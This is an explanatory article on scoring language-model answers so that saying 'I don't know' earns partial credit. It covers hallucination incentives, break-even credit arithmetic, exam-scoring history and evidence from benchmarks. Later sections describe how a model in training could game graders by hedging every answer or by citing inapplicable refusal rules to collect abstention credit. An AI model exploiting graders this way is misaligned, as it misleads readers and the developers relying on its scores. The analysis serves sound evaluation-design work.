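# Partial credit for "I don't know": rewarding honest abstention in language model answers

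## Why grading only for right answers teaches a model to guess

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. It writes an answer by picking one continuation after another, each a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, which they call pretraining, and then adjust it in later stages called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to questions, a grader scores each answer, and the training program changes the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The grader may be a short program that compares the answer with a stored solution, another language model, or a person. Researchers call the model under training a policy, a rule that gives each possible response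 a probability. Graders also score finished models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that developers and buyers use to compare models.

Most graders of factual and mathematical questions award 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model therefore earns 0 when it abstains, that is, when it gives a response such as "I don't know" because it is not sure enough of an answer. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday, where naming any date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and so scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. The score does not include the harm that wrong answers may do to readers.

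In reinforcement learning, an abstention never scores above 0, so the scoring never favors making abstention more probable, while one guess in ten earns a full point. IBM engineer Chris Hay, quoted by the company's news site, IBM Think, described the method on the *Mixture of Experts* podcast as "You got this right, have a cookie".

### The argument of Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses this arithmetic to explain hallucination, the field's word for plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. The paper first argues that some errors are to be expected from pretraining even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

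The proof uses the model as a judge. Take a mixture of texts, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and let the judge call a text valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. On facts that follow no pattern the judge will often be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that the model must then be wrong when it writes, at a rate of at least

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

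Here |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones. For birthdays the ratio is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often such texts actually occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the fit, and training would already have made that change.

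In a simplified setting of random, unrelated facts, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear constantly. Adding examples of abstention to the training text does not remove this lower bound.

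The result covers pretrained models only. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a stored table and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, so later training could in principle remove the errors. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model. Their proof takes any list of models and defines a truth that differs from each model's output on at least one question. It counts any output other than the right answer as a failure, including an abstention. It therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that avoids stating falsehoods by abstaining.

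The second premise is that most tests give no credit for uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Some response must be right, so at least one of the finitely many candidates must have a chance above zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open-ended ones, where the model must write its own answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining even for a model that knows nothing. On an open-ended question, a blind guess may earn practically nothing, and guessing becomes the better choice once the model has some information about the answer.

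Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks from four public leaderboards to see how common such grading is. Nine give no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest problems of a mathematics competition set, Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields) and SWE-bench, in which a model must repair real software and fails whether it submits a broken repair or admits doubt. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so it too may score a bluff above an abstention.

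A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with the same ten benchmarks and the same count. The count reflects the leaderboards as of June 2025, and ten tests chosen for their prominence are a small sample. Some tests at the time did reward abstention. For example, HELM, the evaluation framework behind one of the four leaderboards, also contains a test of social bias on which "I don't know" is often the right answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues claim that such tests have little influence compared with the most prominent ones.

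The third premise is that developers select and train models on scores of this kind. Kalai and colleagues write that, in practice, scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. A developer may use benchmark results to choose between finished versions of a model, or may train the model on benchmark questions, in which case the grader directly shapes the model's policy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example of a benchmark used in both ways.

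The journal version adds an experiment on selection. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models of the time, using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The remedy reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy: from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. When they rescored the same answers, subtracting one point for each wrong one, all four models scored higher with the remedy than without it. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

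A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the remedy. The experiment did not measure how many developers do this, so that part of the argument rests more on general knowledge of the industry than on measurement. In its post, OpenAI claims only that evaluations encourage guessing and acknowledges that they do not directly cause hallucinations.

If the premises hold, models should keep guessing despite the methods researchers have developed to stop it, and so far they have. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of hard questions on law, research, medicine and coding, the average hallucination rates with web search were 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking and 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. These results fit the argument but aren't strong evidence for it, since hard questions also produce errors for other reasons.

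### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA's grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as it can with as few wrong answers as possible, but many reports quote only the share of right answers. In 2025 OpenAI used the benchmark to compare o4-mini with a newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison, once with the plain questions and once with an added instruction that only right answers count and that the model should guess if unsure.

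| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Kalai and colleagues, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Kalai and colleagues, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

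In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model but gives wrong answers about three times as often. Both models are old, and their scores are little guide to current systems, but the comparison still clearly shows that accuracy alone doesn't measure how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining.

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining, not from knowing less. Its abstentions fell by about 62 percentage points, while its right answers rose by about 6. If its other answers stayed roughly as they were, its guesses on questions it had previously skipped were right a little less than one time in ten, close to the rate in the invented question at the start of this section. Right-or-wrong grading counts those 6 points as a gain and carries no penalty for the 56 points of new errors.

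Two details fit less well with the idea that grading explains everything. First, OpenAI released the GPT-5 model even though it scored below its predecessor on accuracy, which suggests that the company considered more than accuracy. Second, o4-mini does not always guess. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, without web access, o4-mini got 23.4% right and 75.0% wrong on SimpleQA, in line with the table, but 35.6% right and 36.1% wrong on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. It presumably left the other 28% or so of the PersonQA questions unanswered. The incentive to guess does not by itself explain why the model abstained far more on PersonQA than on SimpleQA.

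### Giving abstention some credit

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how answers are scored. A grader can deduct points for wrong answers or give an abstention some credit, but less than a right answer earns. The two methods are equivalent for a model deciding whether to answer. If c is the credit for abstaining when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then deducting one point per error, with abstentions scoring 0, corresponds to c = 0.5. Several national examinations have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add to this old idea by proposing that the question itself state the rule and that established benchmarks adopt it. They see little use in more specialized hallucination tests if the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

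A very small credit for abstaining is enough to reverse the SimpleQA ranking. If each abstention earned credit c, then on OpenAI's figures o4-mini would score 0.24 + 0.01c and the GPT-5 model would score 0.22 + 0.52c, so the GPT-5 model would score higher once c exceeded about 0.04. On the later run of plain questions, the threshold is about 0.08.

Developers can make the same change in training by including the credit in the reward, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026). Vempala was more hesitant about changing pretraining. He told IBM Think that treating "I don't know" more leniently at that stage might have undesirable effects, because nobody fully understands why the present method works as well as it does.

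Rewarding abstention may teach a model to abstain too much. Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, objected in the same article that a model which says "I don't know" to every question is not very useful either. The SimpleQA figures show that this is a practical concern. At c = 0.5, the GPT-5 model in OpenAI's comparison would score 0.48 and o4-mini about 0.25, while a program that abstained on every question would score 0.5. The GPT-5 model was right on 46% of the questions it answered, less than the 50% it would have earned by leaving them blank, so reinforcement learning on that score could raise its average reward by training it to stop answering altogether. In the journal experiment, which took three points off for each error, all four leading models scored below zero without the consistency check, even though the question stated the penalty, so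 they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

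## How large the credit should be

Suppose a grader pays 1 for a right answer, c for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, and the model's best answer has a chance p of being right. Answering then earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

while abstaining earns c for certain. Answering pays when p is greater than c, and abstaining pays when p is smaller. The credit is therefore also the break-even probability, the chance of being right at which the two choices earn the same. With c = 0.2, a model should answer any question on which it has more than a one-in-five chance.

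Many tests and training runs subtract points for errors instead of paying for abstentions. To see that this comes to the same thing, start with the payoffs 1, c and 0 and subtract c from each, which leaves 1 − c, 0 and −c. Then divide all three by 1 − c. The payoffs are now 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −c/(1 − c) for an error. Neither step can change which choice earns more, because both treat all three outcomes alike. A credit of c therefore favors the same decision on every question as an error penalty of

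λ = c/(1 − c), or, the other way round, c = λ/(1 + λ)

The two rules also always rank models in the same order, because on a test of n questions, the total score with the credit equals n × c + (1 − c) × the total score with the penalty.

Some researchers use a third scale, on which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The table converts between the three.

| Credit c (right 1, wrong 0) | Error penalty λ (right 1, abstention 0) | Abstention reward (right 1, wrong −1) |
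|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 |

An abstention reward of 0 in the last column is worth half a right answer, even though it looks like no credit. With that reward, a model should abstain on every question it would probably get wrong.

For example, a model might have chances of 0.95, 0.7, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05 of being right on five questions, with the credit for abstaining, c, set at 0.2. If it answers all five, its expected result is 2.25 right answers and 2.75 errors, for a score of 2.25. If it abstains on the last two, it can expect 2.05 right answers plus 0.4 in credit, for a score of 2.45. Its expected errors fall to 0.95, while its expected right answers fall by only 0.2.

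| Credit c | Questions answered | Expected right answers | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 or 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each increase in the credit avoids fewer errors per right answer lost than the one before. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 avoids nine errors for every right answer lost. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 avoids one and a half, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 loses more right answers than it avoids errors.

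### Setting the credit from the cost of an error

A developer who can put a value on each outcome can calculate the credit. If V stands for what an outcome is worth to the user, in any unit, then

c = (V(abstention) − V(wrong)) / (V(right) − V(wrong))

Suppose that a right answer from a company's help assistant saves an employee 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 30 minutes, and an abstention has no effect. The credit should be 30/40, or 0.75. If an abstention instead wastes 2 minutes, because the employee has to read the reply and look elsewhere, the credit drops to 28/40, or 0.7. When an abstention has no effect, the error penalty λ is the harm of an error divided by the benefit of a right answer.

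Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis as examples, which correspond to credits of 0.5 and about 0.99. These values are illustrations, not estimates of harm. They would also consider the time needed to check an answer, which ranges from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. In practice, they recommend that developers choose the penalty empirically, after looking at error and abstention rates on a development set.

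Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm but consider this impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is strongest for public benchmarks, whose maintainers cannot know how a model will be used. A company that trains a model for one product has a much better idea of how much harm the model's errors cause.

When nobody knows how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, a small credit is probably the safer choice for open-ended questions. It discourages guesses that are nearly always wrong and loses few right answers. When GPT-5-mini guessed on the SimpleQA questions it had previously skipped, it was right a little less than one time in ten, so a credit of about 0.1 would have been enough, on average, to make skipping them worthwhile.

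A small credit, however, still favors answers that are more likely wrong than right. At c = 0.2, a model scores better by answering when it has a 30% chance of being right, which few people would want from a medical assistant. A small credit also makes little difference to the score. At c = 0.1, a model that stops guessing on a tenth of the questions, where it had no chance of being right, raises its average score by 0.01. On a test of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the average is about 0.016, so a developer could easily miss the improvement unless they compared the models question by question.

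A large credit prevents more errors, but it works well only if the model can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that can't do this has to treat all questions alike, and it scores higher by abstaining on everything once the credit exceeds its overall accuracy. On a hard test, even a moderate credit may exceed that accuracy.

On multiple-choice questions, the credit must also exceed the expected score from blind guessing, which is 0.25 with four options and 0.5 for true-or-false questions. The credit of 0.2 that worked well in the example above would therefore not deter blind guessing on a four-option benchmark.

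### Chow's rule and an early use in question answering

The break-even rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way for a pattern recognition system, a program that assigns inputs to classes, to decide when to reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates the rule in terms of penalties for wrong classifications and for rejections. The system should reject whenever the expected penalty for classifying is higher than the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the expected penalty for classifying is 1 − p, so the system should reject when p is below 1 − d, which is the abstention credit.

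Chow also found that one can calculate the error rate from the rejections alone. Raising the credit c slightly makes the model abstain only on further questions where its chance of being right is close to c, so each of those answers would have been wrong with a probability of about 1 − c. Adding up these probabilities over all higher credits gives the error rate at the current credit. A developer who trusts a model's probabilities could therefore predict its error rate at any credit by counting abstentions, without an answer key.

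Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, introduced a three-outcome reward to reinforcement learning for question answering. Their system, which was not a language model, searched a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and things joined by labeled relations. It started at the subject of the question and followed up to three links. To find the capital of France, for example, it might go from France to its president and then to the city where he lives. Earlier systems of this kind always gave an answer, even when the correct one was out of reach, as it was for 15.6% of questions sampled from Amazon's Alexa.

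Godin and colleagues added a "no answer" link to every entry in the graph. They gave a reward of 10 for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one, which converts to a credit of only about 0.01 for no answer. The table shows the results per 100 questions, calculated from their reported answer rates and precision.

| Questions | Reward | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
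| Public dataset (FB15k-237) | right or wrong only | 24.8 | 75.3 | 0 |
| Public dataset (FB15k-237) | three-outcome | 23.5 | 35.0 | 41.5 |
| Alexa | right or wrong only | 16.8 | 83.2 | 0 |
| Alexa | three-outcome | 15.6 | 24.6 | 59.8 |

On the public dataset, the system avoided about 40 errors and lost 1.3 right answers. This is good evidence that a tiny credit can remove many hopeless guesses, at least when a system makes a lot of them.

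They chose the payoffs by trying several and keeping those with the highest "QA Score", a kind of average of the answer rate and the share of answers that are right. The choice therefore reflects the weight that score gives to answering, not the harm a wrong answer does to an Alexa user.

Larger credits worked badly. When Godin and colleagues cut the reward for a right answer from 10 to 1.25, which makes c about 0.07, the system answered only about 20% of the questions and got about half of those right. At 0.625, or c of about 0.14, it answered almost nothing. The break-even rule doesn't explain this. When forced to answer every question, the same kind of system had been right about a quarter of the time, so answering everything would have earned about 0.25 per question and abstaining only 0.14. Training seems to have stopped short of the best policy, probably because an untrained system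 hardly ever reaches the right entry. Abstaining therefore earns the most reward at first, and the system may never learn to search. Giving the same reward for abstaining as for a right answer also failed, because the system learned to abstain every time.

### How people behave under these rules

Examiners have faced the same choice for decades. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, describes the usual method, formula scoring, which subtracts 1/(C − 1) points for each wrong answer, where C is the number of options. With four options the penalty is a third of a point, which corresponds to c = 0.25. For any number of options the equivalent credit is 1/C, the chance that a blind guess is right. Somebody who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions can expect 10 right answers, 30 wrong answers and a score of zero, the same as for leaving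 the test blank.

Formula scoring thus cancels the average gain from blind guessing but does not discourage an informed guess. In Frary's example, a person can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions. Guessing among the remaining three gives an expected 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a gain of 1⅔ points. *To Guess or Not to Guess* points out that, under formula scoring, a test-taker's expected score is never lower for answering than for omitting. For years, however, the instructions were not to guess when unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that people who ignored the instructions were likely to score higher than equally able people who obeyed them, and most later instructions encouraged guessing after ruling out an option.

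Even with better instructions, many people omit too many questions. According to Frary, surveys confirm that some test-takers wrongly think random guessing will lower their score. In several studies, people went back to questions they had omitted and answered them correctly more often than chance would predict. Others omit out of timidity, so their scores depend on temperament as well as knowledge. Frary reports that research has found no consistent benefit from formula scoring to offset this. Conversely, a person who firmly believes something false does better to omit, because their answer is less likely to be right than a blind guess. Language models also learn false beliefs from their training text, so they too can do worse than blind guessing.

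Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2013) note in *Do Students Behave Rationally in Multiple Choice Tests?* that students in earlier experiments behaved differently under a credit and the equivalent penalty, which psychometricians treat as interchangeable. Researchers had attributed this to wording, since one rule is presented as a reward and the other as a loss. But *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the rules are equivalent only for risk-neutral people, and its field experiment with multiple-choice exams suggests that risk aversion accounts for the difference.

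Rescaling the credit into an equivalent penalty can change when a cautious student answers, because it puts more points at stake. With a credit of c = 0.5, a right answer scores 1 point more than a wrong one, but with the equivalent penalty of 1, it scores 2 points more. A student who is indifferent to risk would answer under either rule if the chance of being right were above 50%. A cautious student who values x points at 1 − e^(−x), so that each further point matters a little less, would need a chance of about 62% under the credit and 73% under the penalty.

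Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average reward, a risk-neutral objective, so the human results don't carry over directly. The equivalence can still fail in training if the reward contains other terms, such as a penalty for bad formatting, that the developer does not rescale with the rest.

In an algorithms course at the University of Illinois, "I don't know" earned 25% of the marks on any required written problem, in homework or exams. Synonyms and a shrug emoji also counted, but a blank page did not. Since partly correct solutions earned partial marks, students had to compare 25% with the marks they expected from an attempt. Likewise, when a language model's task gives partial marks, whether abstaining would score better depends on the model's expected score rather than its chance of being right.

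The lecturer stopped giving credit for "I don't know" in spring 2020, after 20 years. The University of Illinois' *Meta-Policies* explains that students who lacked confidence often wrote "I don't know" when they could have produced a solution worth more than 25%. Others spent their effort working out whether an attempt would earn more than the credit, and some struggling students gave up on most of the final exam. The lecturer also mentions some evidence that the policy was unfair to women and underrepresented minorities. This is one teacher's account and includes no published figures, but it agrees with Frary's evidence that people often underrate what they know.

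An examiner may also care more about measuring ability accurately than about discouraging guesses. According to a research summary from the Paris School of Economics, the best mark for an omission for that purpose is positive on a short test but negative on a long one, because weaker candidates' answers also carry information once there are enough of them. Many AI benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, so this gives some support to maintainers who want every question answered. However, they would be measuring what a model knows and not how it behaves when it doesn't know.

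### Where the rule can fail

The break-even rule assumes that the model can estimate its chance of being right. If its estimate falls on the wrong side of c, it loses, on average, the difference between c and its true chance. This loss is small when the true chance is near c, but large when the model confidently believes something false. At c = 0.5, answering a question with a true chance of 0.45 loses only 0.05, but answering one with a true chance of 0.1 loses 0.4.

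*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data and reports better results on remote-sensing images. A similar correction is possible for a language model that is predictably overconfident. If the model is right only half the time when its estimate is 0.7, a credit of 0.7 would produce the behavior intended from a credit of 0.5. The correction would have to be recalculated for every model, and perhaps for every subject.

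Such errors are plausible after post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. Afterwards the match was worse. The charts cover one type of question and one model, from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well current models estimate their chances of being right.

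A single credit also has to work for every question. Suppose half of an assistant's questions are about films and should carry a credit of 0.2, while the other half are about drug doses and should carry 0.9. A compromise of 0.55 would lead the model to withhold a film answer with a 40% chance of being right and to give a dose with a 60% chance, and both decisions would be wrong. This is the main argument for credits that vary by question.

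Finally, the test has to include the scoring rule, because a finished model can't learn the credit from rewards as a model in training can. Kalai and colleagues would add a line to each question instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and explaining that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the break-even rule with t in place of c. They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and 0 for ordinary grading, where the instruction would be to make a best guess. The September 2025 version of their paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.

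Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the threshold in the question partly on grounds of fairness between developers. If a benchmark penalizes errors without saying how much, a cautious model and a bold one each do better under some penalties, and developers are unlikely to agree on which penalty is right. If the question states the threshold, one model can in principle do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it abstains, an ability Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. The exact threshold then matters less and could even be random. An evaluator could check behavioral calibration by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

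So far, models seem to respond poorly to a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate science. They told each model that it could abstain, that it should maximize its expected score, and that it would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and gave wrong answers on more than 10%, and their behavior hardly changed as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right on 90% of questions and wrong on 10% averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

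Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models can detect their own uncertainty but have not learned to abstain. Overconfidence could produce some of the same results, since a model that wrongly estimates its chance of being correct at 99.5% should answer even at a penalty of 100. But overconfidence does not explain why some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and answered anyway. Models can follow simpler instructions about guessing, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, but converting a numerical penalty into a confidence threshold and applying it may be harder.

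Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train the skill directly. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in each prompt. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points. When they trained five copies of the model, each with a different one of these penalties held fixed, the rate varied by 34 points across the copies. Another copy, trained on the average penalty of 3.6, did slightly better than the model that was given the penalty in the prompt. The researchers suspect that the training treated the changing penalty partly as noise. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of problem, and larger models may learn the skill more easily. For now, a developer who needs a particular balance between errors and abstentions can rely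 more on training with a fixed credit than on stating one in the prompt.

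## What should count as abstaining, and how the rule changes hedging

The break-even rule assumes that every response is right, wrong or an abstention, but many responses don't fit neatly into any of these classes. Suppose a question asks what year a little-known composer died, and the right answer is 1931. Instead of simply naming a year, a model might reply in any of these ways.

| Response | Sample reply | For giving it the credit | Against |
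|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | "I don't know when she died." | States no falsehood and sends the reader elsewhere | The model may have a good guess |
| Declining without a reason | "I'd rather not answer that." | States no falsehood | The reader can't tell ignorance from unwillingness |
| Refusal on policy grounds | "I can't share personal details." | States no falsehood about the composer | Doesn't depend on what the model knows |
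| Hedged answer | "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure." | Warns the reader | Still gives an answer, which may be wrong |
| Several answers | "1929, 1931 or 1934." | Narrows the search | A longer list is more likely to include the right year |
| Vague answer | "Around 1930." | More likely to be true than an exact year | May be too vague to use |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the composer or her niece?" | Avoids answering the wrong question | May only put off admitting ignorance |

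Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, a "false trichotomy". They defend the three categories as an improvement on right-or-wrong grading, which gives no credit for leaving out dubious details or asking for clarification. In training, though, a model can exploit any response that the grader misclassifies.

### Responses that give no answer

A policy refusal does not come from doubt about the answer. If it also earns the abstention credit c, a model can earn c on any hard question by citing a rule that doesn't apply. When a question set contains nothing that a model should refuse, the grader can give refusals 0. In a mixed set, the grader also needs information about which requests the developer wants the model to refuse, and refusing those requests needs a separate reward.

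Declining without a reason is harder to classify, since the model may or may not be unsure. A grader could give it somewhat less credit than c, so that a model that is going to abstain anyway scores higher by saying it is unsure. But a model that declines for some other reason could then also score higher by saying it is unsure.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives an example of this kind, in which a user asks the model to solve a hard geometry problem. OpenAI labels the reply "This question is too hard for me" a violation, but finds only "minor issues" in a reply that describes two failed approaches, admits that it did not solve the problem and offers to keep trying. The second reply at least shows the user what didn't work. A grader for mathematics could require some sign of an attempt before giving partial credit, but it would then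 have to guard against models that write out failed attempts just to earn the credit. The requirement also makes little sense for questions of pure recall.

Whether a clarifying question deserves credit depends on the original question. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to assume the city in New York and mention the assumption. It counts asking which Rochester the user means as a violation. A wrong assumption here does little harm, because the answer states it and the user can correct it. When a user asks for the roster of the Giants, with no hint of which team, asking is fine. For a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, OpenAI wants the model to explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the drug. It counts both a bare "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pills are ibuprofen as violations.

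Short-answer tests try to exclude ambiguous questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, whose questions were written to have a single, indisputable answer. A clarifying question on such a test can earn at most the abstention credit, since nothing needs clarifying. It may deserve more when the original question is ambiguous. A training program could have a simulated user reply to the clarifying question and then grade the model's final answer, with a small deduction for the extra step.

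### Vague answers and lists

Suppose the model assigns a 30% chance to its best guess, that the composer died in 1931, and an 85% chance to a death within five years of 1930. If abstaining earns c = 0.2, naming 1931 earns 0.3 on average. If the grader accepts any true statement as right, "around 1930" earns 0.85 on average, and "in the last two centuries" earns nearly 1. If the grader treats every vague answer as an abstention, "around 1930" earns 0.2, the same as "I don't know", although it gives the reader much more information.

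A partial mark avoids both results. If an approximate answer earns 0.5 when it is within five years of the true date and 0 otherwise, "around 1930" earns this model about 0.43 on average, more than it would get by naming a year or abstaining. Once the model is more than 50% sure of the exact year, naming it always has the higher expected score. Someone has to decide how close is close enough for each question, which is easy for dates and quantities but harder for names or causes.

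OpenAI wants models to give less precise answers when they are unsure of the details, and so do Kalai and colleagues. OpenAI says a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age should reply "over 100" or "100–150", not "127". Kalai and colleagues compare "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers about a date. Behavioral calibration, as they call it, requires a model to give the most useful response in which its confidence reaches the threshold. A model that is sure of the season but not of the day should name the season.

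Lists create a similar problem. If the grader only checks whether the right year appears in the reply, "1929, 1931 or 1934" has an expected mark of 0.65, the sum of the chances that each year is right. Dividing the mark by the number of answers lowers this to about 0.22, less than the 0.3 for naming 1931 alone. Under this rule, a list can't have a higher expected mark than the model's best single answer, because the list's expected mark is the average of its answers' chances of being right. The drawback is that a model earns nothing extra for a useful shortlist, such as two possible diagnoses that a doctor could tell apart with one test.

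### The hedging loophole

The most tempting mistake is to be generous to hedged answers. A grader might accept "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure" as right, because it contains the right year, and treat the same sentence with a wrong year as an abstention, because the model admitted doubt. Each decision seems fair by itself. Together they give a hedge an average of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × c

Suppose a model has a p = 0.4 chance of being right and abstaining earns c = 0.2. Hedging then earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 on average, answering plainly earns 0.4 and abstaining earns 0.2. In general, hedging beats answering plainly by (1 − p) × c and beats abstaining by p × (1 − c). Both differences are positive whenever the model is neither certain to be right nor certain to be wrong, so it does best to hedge everything, whatever the credit.

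The score also stops measuring what the credit was meant to measure. With c = 0.2, OpenAI's SimpleQA figures give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of 0.32 and o4-mini a score of 0.24. If o4-mini had put "I'm not sure, but" in front of every answer, this grader would have given it 0.39, even though just as many of its answers would have been wrong.

To fix this, the grader can simply ignore the hedge and grade the answer the model commits to, or give every hedged answer only the abstention credit. The table gives the scores for c = 0.2.

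| Rule for hedged answers | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong | Average at a 0.4 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous grader | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Grade the committed answer | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Pay only the abstention credit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Grading the committed answer preserves the break-even rule, since hedged and plain answers score the same. But a model that expresses doubt only about its weakest answers also scores the same as one that expresses doubt at random. Training therefore doesn't reward useful warnings, and the model may stop giving warnings or add them to every reply.

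Giving a hedged answer only the abstention credit does more damage. A model with a 5% chance of being right loses nothing by adding its guess to "I'm not sure", so the credit may no longer prevent such unlikely guesses. At a 40% chance, the model scores twice as much on average by stating its answer without a hedge, so training discourages the warning when readers need it.

A developer can make the committed answer easier to find by requiring a final line that contains either one answer or the words "I don't know". The grader must still read the rest of the reply. Otherwise a model could write "it was probably 1931" in the body and "I don't know" on the last line, giving the reader a guess without risking its score. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) remove abstention from training altogether in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Their model answers every question and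 reports its confidence, and after training the developer withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold.

### Giving hedges their own payoffs

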